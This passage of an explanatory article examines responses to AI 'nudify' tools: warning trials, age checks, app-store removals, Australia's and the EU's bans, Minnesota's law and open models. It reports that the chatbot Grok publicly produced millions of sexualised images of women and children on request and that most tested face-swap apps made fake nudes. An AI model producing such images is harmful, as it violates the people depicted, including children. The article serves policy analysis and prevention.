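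If most people recognise that undressing a stranger with an app is harmful, as the high ratings suggest, the perpetrators' attitudes are unlikely to come from ignorance of that harm. Malik and Idris both knew that fakes could hurt people but treated their own as an exception.

### Would a warning stop anyone?

A warning might work on someone who knows the behaviour is wrong but isn't thinking about that at the time. Flynn and colleagues therefore suggest adding friction, meaning a prompt, warning or blurred image that interrupts someone about to make or send something. They recommend it particularly for private messaging, where these perpetrators did most of their sharing. Such an interruption might reach someone like Malik, who only thought about his behaviour once he got home.

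Jesse called his behaviour "really impulsive", but he had edited the images and chosen which WhatsApp groups to send them to, and he knew at the time that he might cause harm. Eugene avoided photos that anyone could trace back to him. Neither man would have learned anything new from a message explaining that fake images hurt people, although a warning about prison might have worried Eugene.

The authors acknowledge that the evidence on friction is still emerging. In the closest trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues built a men's fitness website that advertised a fake pornography site, which promised free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of the 528 people who clicked, some went straight to the fake site's front page. Others first saw a warning, endorsed by the eSafety Commissioner,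 that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Without a warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw a written warning and 38% of those who saw the warning with a cartoon of a man being arrested. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant.

That is a large drop for one screen of text, and nobody in the trial knew that researchers were watching. But the trial measured attempts to enter a website, and some people may have wanted the pornography without having a picture to upload. The site asked for real images, and the warning was about minors. People who saw a warning also had an extra page to click through, so some may have left because of the interruption rather than the message. This hardly matters to a designer who wants to slow people down, but it matters for deciding what the warning should say.

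*Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three experiments, with 1,628 participants in total, on a ten-minute online educational exercise about the experiences of deepfake victims. The exercise weakened the belief that fakes are harmless and "partly reduced" people's intentions to watch, share or create them. The effect on intentions to watch persisted at follow-ups between one week and one month later. University College Cork announced the exercise as a tool that "reduces harmful engagement", although the experiments measured what people said they intended to do. Someone like Luca, who wanted a quick joke before a party, is also unlikely to take a ten-minute course first.

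He might have seen a warning above his search results. *Think Twice Before You Search*, a report on such warnings, says the use of search engines to find non-consensual sexual images is under-studied. A search engine is a more realistic place for a warning than a nudify site, whose owner earns money when the visitor carries on. People who use an image-editing chatbot may never search for a specialist site, so any warning or refusal would have to come from the chatbot. The interviews took place before using chatbots to undress people in images became widespread, so they can't show how these users behave.

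## Fake nudes of schoolgirls and the companies that make the tools easy to find

Fake sexual images of girls at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a school northwest of Melbourne, circulated online in June 2024, the same month Flynn's team was interviewing perpetrators and victims. The girls were in years 9 to 12, and the school said the material included images of about 50 students. Police arrested a teenage boy, then released him while they kept investigating. Hales covered the case for the news agency AAP in *Experts' AI warning after schoolgirl photos targeted* and asked Flynn about the tools.

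Flynn said an Instagram feed could carry ads for apps and websites that let anyone upload a picture of "any female" and get back a realistic fake nude. She said people had to search for such tools on "underground platforms" three years earlier, but now they were "readily available". She said tech giants should be held responsible for hosting promotion of the apps.

Hales does not report which tool the boy used or how he found it, so the case is not evidence that an advertisement led to these images. Flynn's general point about advertising has better support. Henry writes in *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps. How will it work?* that the Hong Kong company CrushAI ran more than 87,000 ads on Meta's platforms in breach of Meta's rules, and that Meta sued it. Flynn named Instagram even though she has advised Meta, which owns it.

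In guidance for schools, eSafety says it received twice as many reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images in 2025 as in the year before. Between January and March 2026, it also received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff, nearly all of which used pictures taken from school websites or social media. The second figure includes AI dance videos, memes and invented stories about teachers, so it is not a count of fake nudes.

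The regulator advises schools to post fewer photos, crop them and leave out names, but admits that this can't remove the risk. Even if a school deleted every picture on its website, classmates could still get photos from students' social media accounts or take them with their phones. Targeting the tools is therefore more promising than limiting the photos.

### Age checks on nudify sites

Flynn and her co-authors want developers to share responsibility for the abuse, but developers are often hard to reach. In early 2026 eSafety contacted an Argentina-based company whose nudify service was getting nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia, but the company didn't reply, according to eSafety (2026). In May the regulator used industry codes on age-restricted material, which had started in March, to give the company 14 days to keep children out or risk a A$49.5 million penalty. The company then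 blocked Australians from that service and two related ones.

In late 2025, the British company that ran three other services had withdrawn them from Australia after an official warning. About 100,000 Australians a month had been visiting them, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, and students had used them to make fake nudes of classmates. The services later came back under a new owner, with age checks.

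According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, the seven most used nudify services in Australia had all either withdrawn or taken steps to comply by June 2026. Three had returned with age checks, three were offline only until they had them, and one had promised to comply within weeks.

An age check establishes how old the user is, but not whether the person in the photo agreed or how old she is. It may deter a 15-year-old boy who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate, which is useful because so many of the known cases come from schools. Adults, including all the perpetrators Flynn interviewed, can prove their age and carry on. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, acknowledged that age checks were no "silver bullet". The codes exist to protect children from sexual material, so this gap comes from the law eSafety had to work with and is not an oversight.

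Developers also depend on ordinary technology companies, so a site that loses its host or login system has a practical problem even if its owner ignores regulators. Henry cites a July 2025 study of 85 nudify websites, some of which used Google's sign-on system or hosting and delivery services from Amazon and Cloudflare. Eighteen of them earned somewhere between US$2.6 million and US$18.4 million in six months, a range too wide to show much about how profitable the business is.

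### App stores and their own rules

When Flynn called on Apple and Google to remove nudify apps in 2024, both companies already had rules that would have let them do so. Google's rules specifically mention apps that "claim to undress people", including those marketed as a prank.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps it found with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identifies 64 apps that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in something like a bikini: 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both. One of them, DreamFace, which Apple's store rated suitable for nine-year-olds, turned a photo of a woman in a sweater into a video of her dancing topless.

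The group also reports that people had downloaded the apps 705 million times and spent $117 million on them, according to estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic. These figures are a poor measure of demand for fake nudes, because many of the apps do other things and most users may never have used them to make one. But Apple and Google had a financial interest in that spending, since they take up to 30% of in-app purchases.

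After the group and CNBC asked about the apps, Apple said it had removed 28 and Google removed 31. Three months later, the group checked again and found that the stores' advertising and search sometimes sent people to nudify apps, and that autocomplete suggested new searches for them, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Apple then removed 15 more and Google seven, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. Both rounds of removals followed questions from outsiders, which suggests that the companies could recognise the apps once they looked.

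Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested face-swap apps more systematically. Of the 155 they tried by hand, 109 could make a fake nude and 16 more refused only some attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. At most 30 refused consistently, so developers evidently can build a face-swap app that refuses to make fake nudes.

The missing safeguard can be small. In the watchdog group's tests, an app called AI Dress Up detected that it had produced a nude, blurred the picture and warned of adult content, but then offered the user a "tap to view" option. Its Polish developer agreed that the app shouldn't do this and released a stricter Android version the same day he replied to the group.

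Google described a tougher approach in August 2026. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026), a Google executive, says the company tests apps repeatedly after they enter the store, blocks removed apps from earning money through its platforms, and requires developers to give reviewers access to paywalled features. Without that access, an app could keep its worst templates for subscribers. Google will also act against an app that advertises nudifying on any platform, even if the app can't do it. These measures are close to what Flynn and her co-authors want, but Aquino gives no figures for removals, and Google already had a ban in January when outsiders found the 55 apps.

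### Search results, advertisements and copies

People who want a nudify tool can look for one with a search engine, as the perpetrator Luca did. Flynn and her co-authors welcome moves to push such tools down in search results. Henry suggests that search companies also block words like "undress" and show warnings to anyone who searches for them. Under the 2026 codes, eSafety can order search engines to delist a service that doesn't comply. In June it was examining whether search engines and app stores were meeting their own obligations.

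Limits on advertising instead protect people who weren't looking for a nudify app, such as the Instagram users Flynn described to AAP, who see one appear as they scroll. Meta's rules already banned the CrushAI ads, but tens of thousands ran anyway. A lawsuit against one advertiser may discourage others, but Meta, which accepted the ads, is better placed than a court to stop the next one.

Flynn and colleagues recommend that social networks, where the images end up, use image matching. A company turns a known abusive picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and checks new uploads against it to block copies before anyone sees them. Platforms already do this with child sexual abuse material, and Henry wants them to share the fingerprints with one another.

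Matching would help a victim like Kim, who couldn't find out where her image had gone. But it works less well against fakes than against real intimate photographs, which are hard to replace once a platform has blocked them. Someone with a nudify app can run the same clothed photo through it again and get a new picture that the fingerprint may not match. Matching also can't recognise a fake that nobody has reported, and many of the perpetrators in Flynn's research shared theirs in private chats.

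### What Australia's ban covers

The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it would ban nudify tools. It said the onus would be on technology companies and that the ban would not affect "legitimate and consent-based" AI services (Australian Government, *Taking stand against abusive technology*). Parliament passed the measure on 25 November 2026 as part of a wider law that gives online services a duty of care towards users (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The new powers over nudify services were in effect by 4 December. The eSafety Commissioner can now order the removal or blocking of any app or website "predominantly designed or used" for making fake nudes (Telecompaper, *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*).

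The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), let the commissioner order an app store or search engine to remove a nudify app, links to it, or advertising for it, normally within 24 hours. It also let her order a search engine to drop links to an intimate image whose removal she had already demanded. "Ban" is a loose word for this, because the draft did not make it an offence to build or use a nudify app. The law works mainly on gatekeepers, where Flynn said in 2024 that responsibility was missing.

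The word "used" matters because some sellers disguise a nudify app as something more innocent, and a test based only on the developer's intent would reward them for it. Under the draft, the commissioner could act if people predominantly used an app to make fake nudes, whatever its description said.

The draft left two gaps. These notices applied only to app stores and search engines, so they wouldn't have reached an advertisement on Instagram, which was Flynn's example. Most of the face-swap apps that failed the Cornell and Georgetown test would probably escape them too, because people can also use those apps for jokes about celebrities and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the use is abusive. The wider duty of care might cover both gaps, but the draft delayed it until 12 months after royal assent. According to So, the bill also proposed raising penalties to 5% of global revenue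 and aims to let people sue social media companies for harm.

The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps began to apply at almost the same time, on 2 December 2026, according to a European Commission notice that month. The ban, an addition to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. It has an account on X, and users could reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to edit it. From late December 2025, many users asked it to put women and children in bikinis, remove their clothes or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly.

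Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began on the day Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

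The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, estimated just over three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. It counted pictures of men and children as well as women, so the two figures are compatible. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone means the real number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither total is a count of fake nudes, because both methods classified what a picture showed, which was often swimwear, and could not establish whether the person pictured had agreed.

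Even with those deductions, the scale is very large. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more effort to make than an edited photo, but that difference is part of why Grok matters, since it required no effort and was built into an app that people already had open.

In their 2026 paper, Flynn and her co-authors cite research on Grok as a sign that chatbots have made this abuse even easier. They don't discuss xAI's later changes to Grok, which are some of the best evidence for their view that design decisions matter. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later it said it would stop anyone from using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothes. After that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced leotards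 and one-piece swimsuits. The output changed within days of these restrictions, though some of the fall may reflect a craze wearing off. Grok's separate app and website also still made sexual content in private, so the total drop in abuse was smaller than the public drop.

Grok is a harder case for app stores than a nudify app. When the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's store for "nudify", Grok was the first result after an advertisement for another undressing app. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, but neither company did. Removing X would have cut off many people who had never asked for a fake of anyone.

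Indonesia blocked Grok. In *Monash expert*, a set of comments from January 2026, Monash University computer scientist Abhinav Dhall argued against restricting it completely. He preferred clear penalties, quick removal and a requirement that platforms build stronger guardrails. This is Dhall's view, not Flynn's, but it is compatible with the duties on developers that her papers support. His approach also seems better than a block for a product with many legitimate uses, provided the government imposes the requirement.

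The new Australian power would probably not cover Grok, which is hard to describe as predominantly a nudify service because it also answers questions and writes text. Even if most of what its X account posted that week was sexualised pictures, many of them were not nudes.

### Would a broader law catch too much?

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 does cover general chatbots, and Musk's xAI sued to stop it. Masnick and Moody, in *nudification*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, have no sympathy for Musk but think the law is so broad that it violates the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech. The law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and makes no exception for consent. Kathryn Tewson, a legal expert they quote, points out that the law would bar Grok from editing a photo of her to show her in a bikini, even if she asked for it herself.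 In court, xAI argued that the law would also cover images of shirtless men, medical illustrations and political parody.

In September, a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

The objection is a convincing criticism of this law, but a narrower law could answer it. Minnesota's supreme court upheld an earlier state law on sharing intimate images because it required intent and lack of consent and exempted things like journalism. Legislators could write the same limits into a law on nudify tools, and protect providers that make a serious effort to prevent misuse. Even so, a chatbot can't easily tell whether Tewson is uploading a photo of herself or of her neighbour, and a provider that faces a large fine for guessing wrong will probably refuse both requests.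 Some adults would then lose a harmless use of the product, which seems reasonable for nudes but harder to justify for bikinis.

Australia avoids most of this problem by limiting its notices to services that mainly produce fake nudes, but this leaves out Grok and most face-swap apps. A legislature can make the definition broader or narrower, but it can't cover every tool that might be used to undress someone in an image without also covering a lot of ordinary image editing.

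### Tools that nobody can remove

Some AI models are free to download and run on a personal computer, where no app store or search engine controls how people use them. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* finds growing interest in this on the message board's technology section after 4chan closed a board known for fake sexual images in May 2026 and new US takedown rules took effect. The researchers found more than 36,000 posts mentioning AI image tools between late May and early September. Many were about harmless uses, and the count is of posts rather than images, so it doesn't measure how much abuse moved elsewhere. But the posts do show some determined people looking for a way round the restrictions.

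When the Australian government announced its ban, Henry wrote that users could get around it by hiding their location to reach blocked sites, finding nudify chatbots inside messaging apps, or adapting an open model. She argued that government bans and cooperation with industry "won't completely solve the problem".

Flynn and her co-authors concede that their measures are unlikely to eliminate the abuse, but the measures don't have to eliminate it to be worthwhile. Luca clicked on a search result and Danica "played around" with an app. Neither described the patience needed to set up a model at home, and a schoolboy acting on impulse may not have it. Restrictions on gatekeepers should work better on people like these than on the regulars of a deepfake forum. How much abuse they prevent depends on how many offenders belong to each group, which the interviews can't establish. Home tools will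 also get easier to use, so the restrictions may become less effective.

Henry's other proposals don't depend on controlling the software. She wants schools to include deepfakes in lessons on consent, without relying on shame or fear, and bystanders to learn how to challenge a friend who shares one. The people who saw the pictures in Jesse's WhatsApp groups or laughed at Luca's T-shirts could have objected without knowing which tool had been used.
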